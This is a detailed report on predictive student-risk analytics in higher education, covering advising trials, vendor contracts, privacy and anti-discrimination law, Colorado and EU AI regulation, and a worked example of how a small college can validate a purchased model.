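University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* is more optimistic about the results up to fall 2019. It reports that the three universities that followed the programme most closely all kept caseloads at 150 and had statistically significant gains. These were probably Georgia State, Oregon State and Purdue, which the 2021 report names as having early gains. By the end of the fourth year, the gains at Oregon State and Purdue had faded. Both had stopped the special advising after year three, while Georgia State continued, though the final report gives two end dates for Georgia State, spring 2020 and spring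 2022. Perhaps students need this kind of advising until they graduate, or perhaps the early gains were partly luck.

The trial would also understate the benefit of proactive advising if students in the control group were already getting it. That was true to some extent at Georgia State, where the usual advisers also used data to decide whom to contact, yet Georgia State is where the gain appeared. The other universities should have had more room for improvement, because usual advising there mostly meant larger caseloads and less outreach. In a 2019 survey across all eleven, 89% of treated students said an adviser had contacted them at least twice to arrange a meeting, compared with 65% of the control group. Only about 8% of students replied, but the survey suggests that many students got different advising without better results.

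Georgia State may also have had unusually skilled advisers. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 5,269 meetings between the university's trial advisers and students. The advisers' notes contain a lot that a student database doesn't. One student had no permanent home, another had missed classes for lack of textbooks, and a third had a health condition and needed classrooms close together.

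The researchers paired students whose records at enrolment were nearly identical, and tested whether the advice each one received was linked to later grades or enrolment. Five of the 20 types of advice showed such a link, and they made up two-thirds of everything the advisers did. Schechtman and colleagues take this as a sign that advisers were using information an algorithm would lack. But their pairing ignored college grades, which Georgia State's real alerts use, so some of the advisers' apparent insight may have come from the alerts. They also point out that a student who asks for help with next term's timetable was probably planning to return anyway.

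### The argument that tools work if colleges change

Defenders of predictive tools often blame disappointing results on colleges that bought the software and changed nothing else. Tugend's report, which the vendor Jenzabar sponsored, compares predictive analytics to an expensive gym membership that is "effective only if you put in a lot of effort". EAB's case study likewise emphasises that Georgia State's advisers use Navigate every day.

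The trial partly supports this argument, because the one lasting success came at the university that had changed its advising most. But the other ten had a planning year, a training manual, federal money and newly assigned advisers, and most still struggled to change how advising worked. A small college buying the same software without those advantages should expect more trouble. The argument also becomes impossible to disprove if every failure counts as poor implementation.

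The trial also does not show that the changed practice needed a predictive model. Purdue's experience suggests that it may not have. Purdue was one of the universities with early gains, yet Frank Dooley, a senior administrator there, told Tugend that it had examined the predictive part of its system for almost two and a half years and concluded, "We're not getting any value from it." A direct test would give two groups of advisers the same caseloads and training, but give risk scores to only one group. Schechtman and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin's public schools by Perdomo and colleagues that comes closer to this. It estimated the effect of the risk scores themselves and found that it was small.

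### Advisers at community colleges

None of the eleven universities was a community college. The Community College Research Center (CCRC) at Columbia University has studied 26 colleges that received grants to improve advising with technology. As part of that work, Klempin and colleagues interviewed staff at nine public colleges, six of them two-year, between March 2016 and February 2017. Their analysis covers 58 people who had a clear opinion of predictive tools.

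Advisers and others expected to use the tools were more critical of them than administrators. Staff at colleges already using the tools also had more concerns than staff at colleges still planning to, particularly about the predictions' validity, interpretation and ethical use. Only three of the nine colleges had the tools in use across the institution, and just one of those was a two-year college, so something other than experience with the tools may explain why their staff had more concerns. Still, a college that consults only its administrators before buying will probably get too favourable a view.

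The doubts about validity may be justified for new students. Advisers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte disliked their vendor's risk scores, and associate provost John Smail told Tugend that the scores for incoming students were "a flip of the coin". He found it more useful to know which courses and course grades mattered for a particular major.

Evidence on outcomes is limited. *Studying the Integrated Planning and Advising for Student Success (iPASS)*, which examined three institutions in the same grant programme, found that most of their changes to advising were incremental and that they had trouble using predictive tools. Barshay and Aslanian report that the graduation rate at Montgomery County Community College in Pennsylvania rose slightly after the college adopted analytics but was still only 20%. Hall (2017) studied coaching for students whom a predictive model had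 identified as at risk. According to Vasquez and colleagues, the coaching did not significantly raise students' GPAs, and Hall concluded that identifying students is not enough if a college lacks the capacity to help them.

### How many flagged students an adviser can help

Suppose a college flags 30% of its students, and each adviser can spend 15 hours a week on them during a 15-week term. That gives each adviser 225 hours, which has to cover emails, missed appointments and notes as well as meetings:

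| Students per adviser | Flagged students | Hours per flagged student |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 45 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 90 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 210 | 1.1 |

An adviser with 500 students would have 150 flagged students, as many as a trial adviser had in total. Georgia State's trial advisers logged about 22 interactions per student over four years, or nearly three a term. Matching that rate for the 150 flagged students would take about 27 interactions a week, not counting any with the other 350.

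At Charlotte, only about 40% of students replied when advisers contacted them about an emerging risk. At that rate, 60 of the 150 would reply. In the most serious cases, students who replied went on to improve their grades and earn more credits than those who didn't, but students who answer an adviser's email may be more motivated to begin with.

A better model would rank the right students higher, but it wouldn't give advisers more time to help them. A college with 3,000 students would need 20 advisers instead of six to reduce caseloads from 500 to 150. At the $70,000 assumed earlier, the 14 extra advisers would cost $980,000 a year, more than three times the typical price of a vendor's product. Colleges that lack analysts probably lack that money too. They might do better to flag only as many students as their advisers can properly help.

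### Using a score to push students out

A college can also improve its retention rate by pushing out the students it expects to lose. In 2016, the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland faced public condemnation for allegedly planning this. According to Klempin and colleagues, the president allegedly wanted to use a survey of new students to identify those most likely to drop out and encourage them to leave before the university counted them in the retention figures used for college rankings. It is unclear who supplied the survey, so the dispute isn't evidence against any particular vendor.

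Persuading students with high risk scores to leave before the official count is tempting because it can raise a college's retention rate even when the model is wrong about many of them. Suppose a college has 400 new students and 320 would return the next year, a retention rate of 80%. The college persuades 20 students with high risk scores to leave before the count. If all 20 would have left anyway, 320 of the remaining 380 return and the rate rises to 84%. If half of them would have returned, 310 of the 380 return and the rate still rises to 82%, although the college has pushed out ten students who would have stayed.

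A college can raise its reported retention rate by pushing out students who are less likely than average to return, and even a poor model is good enough to pick them. Colleges have an incentive not to offer help, because it costs money and may not raise the rate. A college that judges its student-risk model only by the official retention rate could mistake pushing students out for success.

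## What contracts and the law require of a bought model

No US federal law requires a student-risk model to be accurate. If a college wants its vendor to disclose whose records trained the model, or to report changes to it, the college usually has to require this in the contract. Colorado and the European Union have passed laws on automated decisions in education, but these may not cover ordinary advising.

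### What to ask a vendor for

Iris Palmer of New America wrote *Choosing a Predictive Analytics Vendor* in 2018 to help administrators question vendors. The guide draws on interviews with 38 people, about a quarter of whom worked or had worked for software companies, including EAB and Hobsons. Some colleges reported that their vendor's model had flagged every student as at risk. Others had paid to learn that GPA was the best predictor of success. Palmer doesn't say how many colleges had these problems or which vendors were involved.

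*Ethical Oversight of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Kane and Davis, 2026) describes an earlier tool at Washington State University that put students from every year into a single model. Students close to finishing had already shown they could succeed, so by comparison almost all new first-year students looked likely to drop out. The university now fits separate models for each campus, and for first-time and transfer students. A college whose model flags nearly all its new students could ask the vendor whether the model compares them with seniors.

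Palmer's main recommendations each guard against a different failure:

| What to ask for | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The colleges and students behind the training data, and how far back the records go | A model fitted to students unlike the college's own |
| A list of all predictors, with notice of any change | Predictors the college doesn't know about, such as race at Texas A&M |
| A pilot on the college's own records before a long contract | A model that flags everyone, or one group far too often |
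| An analysis of disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups | Unequal treatment that nobody notices |
| A rebuilt model at least once a year | Scores based on outdated patterns |
| Return of the data by a set date and in a set format | Being unable to switch vendors |
| Terms for bankruptcy or a takeover, and the names of subcontractors | Student records passing to a company the college didn't choose |
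| A plan for data breaches that assigns liability | Disputes over who warns students and who pays |
| Help with evaluation, including comparison groups | Crediting the software with gains that had other causes |

When a contract ends, some vendors refuse to return the cleaned version of a college's data and instead destroy it. An office with two analysts may have spent months helping to clean those records, and would have to start again with the next vendor. Palmer recommends that the contract state who owns the original, cleaned and derived data and forbid the vendor to sell any of it.

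The takeover clause matters even when a model starts out at a university or nonprofit, as PAR's members discovered. Purdue licensed its Course Signals system to the software company Ellucian, and the University of Maryland University College turned its analytics tool into a separate company. A useful clause would let the college leave without penalty and take its data when the vendor changes hands.

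A vendor that helps evaluate its own product has a conflict of interest, though a small college may have no other help. Palmer advises checking whether the research behind a product is independent and peer-reviewed. A college could also agree with the vendor on the comparison group and the outcome before anyone sees the results.

### Where the guide's tests are too weak

Palmer suggests asking for an AUC of at least 0.75 and being suspicious of 0.99 or more, which usually means the training data included information that revealed the outcome. The guide also calls a model solid if its Brier score is below 0.22. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of leaving and the actual outcome, counted as 1 for leaving and 0 for staying, so lower is better.

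A useless model can pass the second test. If a share *p* of students leave and the model gives every student the score *p*, then

Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

At a college where 20% of students leave, a model that gives every student a 20% risk of leaving has a Brier score of 0.16. This is well under the limit, even though the model can't tell any two students apart. The same happens wherever fewer than about a third of students leave. A contract should instead require a Brier score clearly below *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of that college's students who leave.

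The disparate impact analysis should cover error rates and calibration by group, since flag rates alone don't show whether the flags were right. The contract should also limit what the vendor can call a trade secret.

A small college may not be able to get such terms. *Choosing a Predictive Analytics Vendor* cites an estimate of $30,000 to $100,000 a year for a vendor's product, plus up to $75,000 for setup. That is well below the figure of $300,000 a year that Wiley gave Barshay and Aslanian, and it makes buying look more sensible for a small college. But a customer paying $30,000 has little bargaining power and may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Colleges that buy together, as Mississippi's do, are in a better position to insist on such terms.

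### An oversight committee at Washington State

Colleges have to decide for themselves how advisers should use a score, because a contract can't settle that. Washington State University gave the job to a committee in 2022. The committee began with 13 members from advising, admissions, student affairs, IT and other offices, and met every three to four weeks. The university's own institutional research office had built the model, so the committee didn't have to deal with a vendor keeping details secret.

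The committee ruled out some data as too intrusive, such as students' card swipes into their halls of residence. It later scored the project using questions adapted from a British government framework. Of the seven members who voted, none agreed that information about the project was publicly available, and five disagreed. Only one agreed that there were proper mechanisms for scrutiny, while three agreed that the project was fair. Six members seem to have voted on whether the legal requirements were clear; one agreed and four were neutral.

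These votes came from people inside the university, and the committee's two chairs wrote the study. Kane and Davis don't report whether oversight made the predictions fairer or helped any students. Still, to the university's credit, members gave their own project poor marks, which led to requests for a website explaining the model, better training for advisers and someone with legal expertise. The university invited its privacy officer to join the committee. It has not yet added students, though members strongly supported involving them.

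Advisers had complained that they couldn't act on many of the factors behind a score, such as the characteristics of a student's high school. So the university rebuilt the model to predict whether a student will fail a course in the first term, and it is now testing the new version. A college that buys its model would need the vendor to agree to such a change. It could copy the rest at modest cost by having three people meet once a term to decide which data are off limits and write down what advisers may do with a score.

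### How FERPA lets a vendor have the records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally requires colleges that receive federal education money to get a student's written consent before disclosing identifiable information from the student's education records. Getting consent from every student would be impractical for a risk model, so vendors rely on an exception for "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest in the records.

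Federal regulations let a college treat a company as a school official on three conditions. The company must do work for which the college would otherwise use its own employees. The college must have direct control over how the company uses and keeps the records. The company may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them and may not pass them on without authorisation. The college must also tell students each year whom it counts as a school official and what it considers a legitimate interest.

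Predicting which students will leave is work an institutional research office could do, so the first condition is easy to meet. A small college that has accepted a vendor's standard terms will find it harder to show direct control. This is another reason to spell out in the contract what the vendor may do with the data and when it must delete them.

FERPA regulates who sees student records but not how good the predictions are. A vendor can comply while selling a model that ranks students no better than chance, or one that works much worse for women than for men. Students have the right to inspect their education records, which probably include a risk score the college keeps on file. They can also ask the college to correct errors such as a misrecorded grade, but they can't use that right to contest a prediction calculated from correct data.

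The law is also vague about whether a vendor may use one college's records to improve a model for others. Using identifiable records this way is hard to reconcile with the third condition. But once the vendor has removed everything that could identify a student, FERPA no longer applies, and the vendor can use the data for product development unless the contract forbids it. FERPA doesn't mention model weights, which normally don't identify anyone. A college might reasonably allow this reuse, since small colleges benefit from models trained on more students. In return, it could ask which other colleges' data were used to train the model it gets.

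FERPA is weakly enforced. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students can't sue under it, so they can only complain to the Department of Education. The department can withhold a college's federal funding, but that penalty is so severe that the department is unlikely to impose it over a vendor's contract. Kane and Davis call the law inadequate for current analytical tools. They cite a review of 151 American universities, which found that privacy policies mostly covered traditional records such as grades and neglected card swipes and learning management system data.

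### Race as a predictor and in thresholds

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by colleges that receive federal money, and the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause also binds public colleges. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Treating people differently by race is lawful only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. The case was about admissions, and it is unsettled how the ruling applies to a risk score used in advising.

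The legal risk of including race in a model depends largely on how the college uses the score. If a college gives its 100 mentoring places to the students with the highest risk scores, including race can mean that one student gets a place and another with an otherwise identical record does not. The college could argue that it included race to correct a bias like the one in Virginia's course model, not as a preference, but it would be taking a real legal risk, probably for little gain in accuracy.

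Separate thresholds by race are even harder to defend. Suppose a college flags Black students at a predicted risk of 30% and White students at 40%. A Black student and a White student who both score 35% are then treated differently only because of race. Thresholds that differ by sex are subject to Title IX and a somewhat less strict constitutional test. Resetting a single threshold for all students raises neither problem.

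The law offers much less protection against a model that leaves out race but makes more mistakes about one group. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025, the president ordered the agencies to give such cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. The Department of Education has separate regulations, so a college should check their current wording. Under these policies, the federal government is more likely to object if a college uses race to correct the model's errors than if it leaves them uncorrected.

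A college can still measure errors by race, because measuring them doesn't change how it treats any student. If it finds a gap, the safest remedies apply to everyone, such as collecting better data on new students or lowering the threshold for all. The college also needs to document why it uses even race-neutral data, because the Justice Department warned in July 2025 against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race. Washington State's start-of-term model, for example, included income, poverty and demographic figures for the postcode of each student's previous school. A college using such data should be able to show that they improve the predictions.

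### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

The most relevant state law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about access to several kinds of opportunity, including education. The law replaced an earlier one that never took effect, and dropped the earlier law's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the company xAI might delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave its starting date as 1 January 2027.

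The act probably doesn't cover most advising, because it excludes routine student support that doesn't materially influence a decision about access to education. A score that determines whom an adviser emails first should therefore be excluded, but one that helps decide who keeps a scholarship should not. The answer is less clear for a score used to allocate places in a limited mentoring programme, because the act also counts restricting access to a "service" as an adverse outcome.

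Where the act applies, the vendor must describe the model's intended uses, the categories of training data and the known limitations, and must announce significant updates. The college must notify students beforehand that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against a student, the college has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The student can then have inaccurate data corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human review. Colleges can do all this through their existing FERPA procedures.

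The vendor's duties apply only if it marketed the product for such decisions or contracted for that use. A vendor could therefore restrict the scores to advising in its contract. If a college then used them to award scholarships, it would still owe students explanations, but the vendor would not have to supply the information behind those explanations. The act also limits the vendor's liability for discrimination when a college uses a product in a way the vendor did not intend. For intended uses, it voids any contract clause that makes either party cover liability for the other's discrimination.

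Colorado has yet to settle the details. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require vendors that withhold information as a trade secret to cite the legal basis for doing so and provide enough of the information in another form. It would also require that a student who lost a scholarship because of a risk score be told the score. The department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the revised draft still went beyond the act, and asked for another year to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he or she has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.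 Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but matter less for colleges. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only tools that substantially replace human judgement. Public colleges are therefore exempt, and an adviser who uses a list of flagged students to decide whom to call is still exercising judgement. Colorado's act has no minimum size and includes nonprofits.

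### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should get, and detecting cheating in tests. The list does not name dropout prediction. A model that predicts course failure and steers a student's studies might count as evaluating learning outcomes, and one that controls entry to an advanced programme would fit the list better. Listed systems that pose little danger can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if they profile individuals, as student-risk models do.

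The provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, must manage its risks, document how it works and test its accuracy. The training data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where customers will use the system. Of these laws, this requirement comes closest to regulating distribution shift. The deployer, here the college, must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and inform the people affected by decisions the system helps make. Public institutions must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

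These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and other listed uses, the National Law Review reports. The amendment also clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market before then, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment widens the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. This will make it easier for a provider to check a model's errors by ethnicity.

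The Act's bans already apply, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out. One forbids inferring students' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Austin Community College's emotion-analysis project could be illegal in Europe if it uses such data to infer students' emotions.

The EU AI Act normally doesn't apply to an American college that uses a model only on its own campus, but it may apply to the college's vendor if the vendor also sells in Europe. Such a vendor will have to document training data and accuracy for its European customers, and an American college could ask for a copy of that documentation.

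### Which duties a small college can carry out

A small college can publish a notice that it uses risk scores, correct wrong records, and forbid staff to use the scores for scholarships or admissions, all without its vendor's help. Forbidding those uses costs nothing and would keep most colleges clear of the strictest parts of Colorado's act.

Colorado requires human reviewers to be trained, to have the authority to change the decision, and to look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the score. An adviser with 500 students could do that for a few scholarship appeals a year, but not for every student the model flags.

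The college depends on the vendor to tell it whose records trained the model, which predictors it uses, what its known weaknesses are and when it changed. Colorado's act allows for this by requiring a college to give students details of the tool and its data only to the extent that the vendor has supplied them. If the vendor withholds those details, the student may learn very little even though the college has complied.

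A college can check a model's accuracy itself if it has the scores. It needs a contract that lets it export every student's score each term and keep the file, because a system that updates scores nightly may not preserve the old ones.

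## How a small college can check a bought model

Checking a model takes little more than a spreadsheet, the students' scores and a list of who came back. The example here follows an invented college with 600 first-year students, of whom 240 (40%) don't return the next fall. The college has one analyst, and enough advisers to see 150 of the first-year students in the spring term. It has just bought a model trained partly on other colleges' students. The vendor advertises an AUC of 0.78.

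### Getting scores for a past cohort

The analyst asks the vendor to score the students who entered in fall 2025, using only data that was available on 10 January 2026, including first-term grades. The college now knows which of these students returned in fall 2026. No adviser had seen a score for them, so the scores could not have affected the advice they received.

The vendor must use only data that existed on 10 January. A student who left in March has no spring credits, so a model run on today's records would appear to predict a departure that has already happened. The test should also leave out anyone who had withdrawn by 10 January, though all 600 students were still enrolled then. The vendor must also confirm that it didn't train the model on this cohort.

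The analyst then makes a table with one row per student, showing the score, first-term GPA, any groups the college wants to compare, and whether the student returned. If the college knows which students transferred elsewhere, it can run the check again without them.

### Comparing the score with first-term grades

To calculate the AUC, the analyst ranks the students from 1 (lowest risk) to 600 (highest) and adds up the ranks of the leavers. If that sum is *R*, and there are *n*₁ leavers and *n*₀ stayers, then

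AUC = ( *R* − *n*₁(*n*₁ + 1) / 2 ) / ( *n*₁ × *n*₀ )

Here the leavers' ranks add up to 89,400, so the AUC is (89,400 − 28,920) / 86,400 = 0.70.

The AUC is below the advertised 0.78, but the model isn't necessarily flawed. People who resemble one another are harder to rank, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). They cite a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the original patients to 0.64 on new ones. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more alike.

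A more useful comparison is with a free rule, such as calling the students with the lowest first-term GPA. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) found that college GPA was the top predictor after the first year. IES's *Identifying Students At Risk Using Prior Performance Versus a Machine Learning Algorithm*, a federal report on Pittsburgh's public schools, found that a machine-learning model and simple flags, such as having failed a course the previous quarter, were similarly accurate.

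At the invented college, ranking students by GPA gives an AUC of 0.67, so the vendor's score is ahead by 0.03. Both figures come from the same 600 students, so chance tends to push them up or down together. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as

*V*(difference) = *V*₁ + *V*₂ − 2*C*

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the two AUCs and *C* is their covariance. If the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.6, the margin of error is about 0.04, compared with 0.06 if the analyst wrongly treats them as independent. Either way, the vendor's lead could be due to chance.

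If the vendor's score does predict better, the analyst may want to know why. MDRC's *Using Predictive Analytics to Combine Indicators of Third-Grade Reading Proficiency* compared a published national benchmark, the same test scores refitted to the district's own results, and a machine-learning model. Including the refitted scores separates the benefit of local data from the benefit of a complex method. A college could do the same by fitting a small regression on GPA and credits to data from its previous cohort.

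### Predicted and observed departures

Next, the analyst sorts the students by score into five equal bands and compares the average score in each with the share who left.

| Band (120 students each) | Average predicted risk | Students who left | Observed rate | Observed odds ÷ predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 41% | 78 | 65% | 2.7 |
| Second | 27% | 60 | 50% | 2.7 |
| Third | 19% | 46 | 38% | 2.6 |
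| Fourth | 13% | 34 | 28% | 2.6 |
| Lowest scores | 8% | 22 | 18% | 2.6 |

The model predicted about 130 leavers, but 240 students left. Its odds are too low by nearly the same factor in every band (last column), so the base-rate correction described earlier would fix the error. It would raise a score of 20% to about 40%, for example. Real figures would be less regular, because an observed rate of 50% among 120 students has a margin of error of nine percentage points.

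If the last column rises or falls steadily from band to band, one factor won't be enough. The analyst can then fit

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *b* × log( *s* / (1 − *s*) )

where *s* is the vendor's score and *p* the corrected risk. A value of *b* below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for example, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 10% becomes 25%. The analyst should fit the correction to one cohort and test it on the next, because any correction will look good on the students used to make it.

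### Choosing 150 students

The vendor's default threshold flags students whose predicted risk is at least 50%. Because the scores are too low, only 25 students are flagged, although the advisers can meet with 150. The college should instead flag the 150 students with the highest scores, which here means a threshold of about 30%.

Of those 150 students, 94 left. The 150 students with the lowest GPAs included 88 leavers, and 150 students chosen at random would have included about 60. Most of the names are on both lists:

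| | Students | Students who left |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 100 | 66 |
| Only on the vendor's list | 50 | 28 |
| Only on the GPA list | 50 | 22 |

The methods differ only in the last two rows. The vendor's score found six more leavers, with a margin of error of about 14, so the true difference could be anywhere from 20 more to eight fewer. If the product costs $30,000 a year, the low end of the estimates in Palmer's guide, finding each of the six extra leavers costs $5,000, not including the cost of helping them.

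New students don't have a college GPA in September, so a college that wants to call them then should use high-school grades as the baseline for testing the vendor's first-day scores.

### What the check can reveal about small groups

The college also wants to know whether the model works for its 60 students over 25, of whom 30 left. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC. If *A* is the AUC,

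SE = √( [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / ( *n*₁ × *n*₀ ) )

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random leavers both have higher scores than a random stayer, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random leaver has a higher score than two random stayers. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as

*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

For an AUC of 0.70, *Q*₁ is 0.538 and *Q*₂ is 0.576. Subtracting *A*², which is 0.49, leaves 0.048 and 0.086. For the whole cohort,

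SE = √( [ 0.21 + 239 × 0.048 + 359 × 0.086 ] / 86,400 ) = 0.022

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 0.04. The same calculation for the older students gives a much wider interval:

| Students tested | Leavers | Stayers | SE | 95% interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 240 | 360 | 0.022 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| Students over 25, one year | 30 | 30 | 0.068 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
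| Students over 25, four years | 120 | 120 | 0.034 | 0.63 to 0.77 |

An AUC of 0.70 for the older students is therefore compatible with a model that ranks them barely better than chance and with one that ranks them very well. The margin of error for the gap between their AUC and that of the other 540 students is slightly larger, about 0.14. If the true AUC were 0.60 for older students and 0.70 for everyone else, the college would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" at a college this size is therefore very weak evidence that the model is fair.

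Published research has the same problem. At University B, the smallest in the four-university study, Gardner and colleagues report standard errors of 0.09 to 0.19 for the AUC gap. They could not calculate an AUC for some smaller groups because everyone in the group had the same outcome.

The analyst can still look at the individual cases. If the list of 150 missed 18 of the 30 older leavers, reading those 18 records might show that most had no high-school GPA on file and that the vendor had filled in an average. The college could then ask the vendor to fix that specific problem, though its estimate of the AUC gap would be no more precise.

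### Pooling years or colleges

Halving the standard error takes four times as many students. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80 with a one-sided test requires 158 leavers and 158 stayers in each group. The college would need more than five years of data on its older students to reach those numbers. Van Calster and colleagues cite a looser rule of thumb that testing a model at all requires 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. The invented college meets this in one year, but a college with 200 new students and 40 leavers a year would need three to five years.

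Combining four years of the college's records assumes that the model worked about equally well throughout. That is doubtful if the vendor updated the model, the college changed its grading or the pandemic fell within those years. Rescoring all four cohorts with the current model solves the problem of vendor updates, provided the vendor didn't train it on those cohorts. Looking at each year separately before combining them may reveal the effects of grading changes or the pandemic.

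Four similar colleges that use the same product could get the same precision in one year by combining their results, assuming the model treats older students similarly at all four. If the vendor fits a separate model for each college, the combined result describes the vendor's method rather than any one model.

The colleges should each calculate their own AUC and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Putting all the students in one table can be badly misleading. If two colleges have 600 students each, and 20% leave one and 50% leave the other, a model that gives every student their own college's departure rate can't rank the students within either college, so its AUC at each is 0.5. In the combined table its AUC is 0.66, because it gives higher scores to students at the college where more of them leave. Averaging also lets the colleges share a few totals and keep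 their student records private.

### When advisers act on the scores

Next year the check becomes harder to interpret, because advisers will have used the scores. Suppose the next cohort is identical and advisers persuade 20 of the 94 likely leavers on the list to stay. Only 74 of the 150 flagged students now leave, so the share of correct flags falls from 63% to 49% and the AUC from 0.70 to about 0.65. Both measures fall even though the model hasn't changed, because the analyst counts the 20 students who stayed as false alarms.

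*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in hospitals, where a model can become a "victim of its own success". If a warning of septic shock leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the patient's recovery makes the warning look wrong. Staff may then stop trusting a model that is helping them.

Updating the model on these results can make matters worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a model retrained after help has worked can underestimate the risk for people who don't get it. At the college, the new model would learn that students with low grades often stay. It would then give similar students lower risk scores, advisers would stop calling them, and more of them would leave. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter what they predict, notes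 that retraining may only restart the cycle.

Conversely, if an adviser responds to a high score by suggesting that college may not be right for a student, and the student leaves, the prediction looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can do harm and still rank people accurately once it is in use, and that a fall in its AUC may be a sign of benefit. After the first year, then, the college can't tell from a change in AUC whether using the model was a good idea.

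The college should keep its results from the cohort whose scores advisers hadn't yet acted on, and record which students advisers contact from then on. Contact can change students' outcomes, which distorts later checks of the model. Leaving contacted students out of those checks doesn't solve the problem, because they are mostly the ones with the highest scores.

A small lottery would work better. Advisers could call the 100 students with the highest scores, then fill the other 50 places at random from the next 100. The college couldn't have helped all of those students anyway, and their risks are similar. Advisers could leave any student they already know to be in trouble out of the draw and help them directly. The college could then see what happens to the students who weren't chosen and compare them with those who were to find out whether the calls work.

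*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes a similar but large trial, published in 2020. The trial randomly selected students with a 31–40% predicted chance of completing to receive motivational contact, and significantly more of the selected students stayed. The invented college's lottery would be far smaller, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points after one year and 10 after four. It could detect a very effective programme fairly soon, but detecting a modest effect would take many years or several colleges. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether acting on predictions changes outcomes, and suggests repeating the test because the result may change over time.

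### Why one good result is not enough

The vendor may respond to a disappointing check by citing a successful one at another college. Medical researchers have studied this kind of evidence closely, because hospitals often use models developed elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a single test shows only how a model performed in one place at one time, since patients and measurement practices vary between places and change over time.

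*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can work well at some sites and badly at another. A model trained at Johns Hopkins predicted recurrence in patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Its average error was below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 35 in Graz. About a quarter of patients in Rotterdam and Yokohama were free of recurrence after five years, similar to the share at Johns Hopkins, compared with 62% in Graz. Someone who tested the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have concluded that it worked everywhere. A college should therefore ask what share of students leave the college that the vendor cites as evidence, and compare it with its own.

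A single overall result can also hide differences within one institution. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict death after a heart-valve procedure at five Dutch hospitals. At every hospital, the predictions were markedly worse for patients who didn't resemble those in the training data than for patients who did. A college could do a rough version of this check by testing the model separately on part-time or older students if the vendor's other clients have few of them.

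A model's predicted risks can also become less accurate over time, and the AUC may not show it. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC did not systematically decline. Each year, the college should therefore check the table of predicted and observed departures as well as the AUC, because a model that does well there in 2026 may not do well in 2028.

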